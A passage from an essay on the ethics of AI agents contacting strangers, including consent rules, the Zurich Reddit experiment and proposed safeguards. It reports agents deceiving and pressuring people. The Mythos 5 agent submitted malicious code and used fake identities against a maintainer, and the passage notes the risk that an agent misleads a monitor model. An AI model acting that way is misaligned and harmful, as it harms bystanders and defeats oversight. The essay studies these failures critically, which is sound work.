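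In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

The institute accepts part of the blame. Some of the instructions were faulty and made the task look impossible to complete as intended, and none explicitly told the agents not to deceive outsiders. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

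Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In simulated versions of the incident, it often claimed that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. So confusion about the setting can't fully excuse what it did.

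Nobody can ask for consent from people they don't expect to involve, so these outsiders depended on the limits built into the test. When the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

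### Consent, deception and review

Researchers normally need informed consent from the people they study. They tell participants what the study is for, what will happen and what the risks are, and participants can refuse or leave. The main US regulations, the Common Rule, let a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards.

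Deception has to meet similar conditions. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows it only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe distress. They must explain the deception to participants as early as they can (debriefing) and let them withdraw their data. An independent board judges the plan because researchers have an interest in thinking their own study worthwhile.

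Some accepted research takes up strangers' time without their consent. For example, economists measure discrimination by sending employers made-up job applications. Review boards have approved such studies because the burden is small and employers who knew about the test would behave differently.

The Christmas emails would pass the minimal-risk test but not the practicability test, because the Village could have invited people to sign up for an act of kindness. The attack on Shambaugh would fail the minimal-risk test.

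In an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity and politics of the user being replied to, based on that user's earlier posts. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it had ended.

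A faculty ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. The researchers argued that the topic was important and that they had read every comment before posting it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion with downloaded posts from the forum, without experimenting on its users. This weakens the case for deceiving users, though a test on downloaded posts can't show whether a comment changes the recipient's mind in a live discussion.

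The Zurich researchers hid that an AI had written the comments and measured the comments' effect on users, so deception was part of the design. In the other three cases, the organisers were studying the agents, and outsiders were bystanders. Even where research rules apply, they can leave bystanders unprotected. The Common Rule protects people about whom a researcher collects information, which may not include someone who only receives an agent's email.

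Companies and hobbyists mostly fall outside these rules. The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities extend it to their other studies. A startup that funds its own agent-run shop or a hobbyist who runs an agent on a rented server generally doesn't need a review board's approval. They still have to obey privacy, employment and defamation law and the platforms' terms. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

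These obligations help only if someone can find the person responsible. The Zurich researchers had an employer, moderators who knew about the study and a paper that could be withdrawn. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who ran a less supervised "social experiment", remained anonymous.

### Are small harms worth the lessons?

The best argument for these experiments is that companies will deploy such agents widely whether or not anyone studies them first. An unwanted email from a small, publicly logged project takes up a minute of its recipient's time and may reveal a fault that would otherwise turn up in millions of emails. Willing participants can't fully replace strangers, since people who expect an experiment may be more patient with an agent or try harder to trick it.

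The objection is that the organisers get findings and publicity by using other people's time without asking. Each organiser also sees only a small part of the time lost. If an agent sends 300 emails and each takes a minute to read and delete, the recipients lose five hours between them. If 10,000 operators do the same, the total is 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

Justifying these experiments by their lessons also depends on organisers learning those lessons promptly. The Village's organisers knew by November 2025 that their agents were sending strangers unsolicited and often false emails, but they changed the instructions only after Pike complained. The first emails can be defended as an unexpected result, but the Christmas emails are harder to defend because the organisers already knew about the problem and had an easy remedy.

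Ordering supplies for a real café is easier to justify, because testing whether an agent can run one requires real suppliers, and they get paid. That doesn't justify sending emails in an employee's name or hiding from interviewees that the interviewer is an AI. The café could have operated without those emails, and Mona recruited staff without hiding that it was an AI.

### Measures that would help

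Disclosure takes little effort and gives people the information they need to refuse. It does not prevent lost time, since Pike lost time even though he knew at once that an AI had written to him.

Human approval of outgoing messages deals with that problem better. At a minute per message, approving 300 emails would take an organiser five hours, so the organiser would bear some of the burden. Approval would probably have stopped the thank-you notes and, if the operator is telling the truth, the attack on Shambaugh. But approval isn't enough by itself, since the Zurich researchers approved every comment themselves. The approver also needs rules about what to reject, and preferably no stake in the result.

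As with payment limits, an approval rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is weak. Willison first thought the Village should disable its agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could open another account elsewhere. The scaffold or the network has to block unapproved messages. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if the monitor is another model, an agent could mislead the monitor by falsely claiming that its targets are simulated.

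Recruiting volunteers is the most direct way to solve the problem of consent. The employees who let agents trade their belongings in Project Deal had agreed to take part, and after the Christmas complaints the Village's agents built a prototype for people who wanted to opt in. Tests with volunteers are less realistic, but an experimenter could start with them and contact strangers only if volunteers aren't enough to answer the question.

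Compensation works for suppliers, who can charge for a changed order, and for volunteer projects, which can accept a donation for the time they spend on an agent's code. Operators can't offer money to a police officer handling a permit, because it would look like a bribe. Money also doesn't repair a reputation, so an operator whose agent attacks someone in a post should at least remove the post and publish a correction.

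Every agent that contacts outsiders should also give the name and contact details of a person who can stop it. This would have spared Anthropic the blame for the Village's emails and given Shambaugh someone to write to on the first day. Hobbyists may have good reasons not to publish their names, so platforms could instead keep verified contact details for the owners of automated accounts and forward urgent complaints without identifying them.
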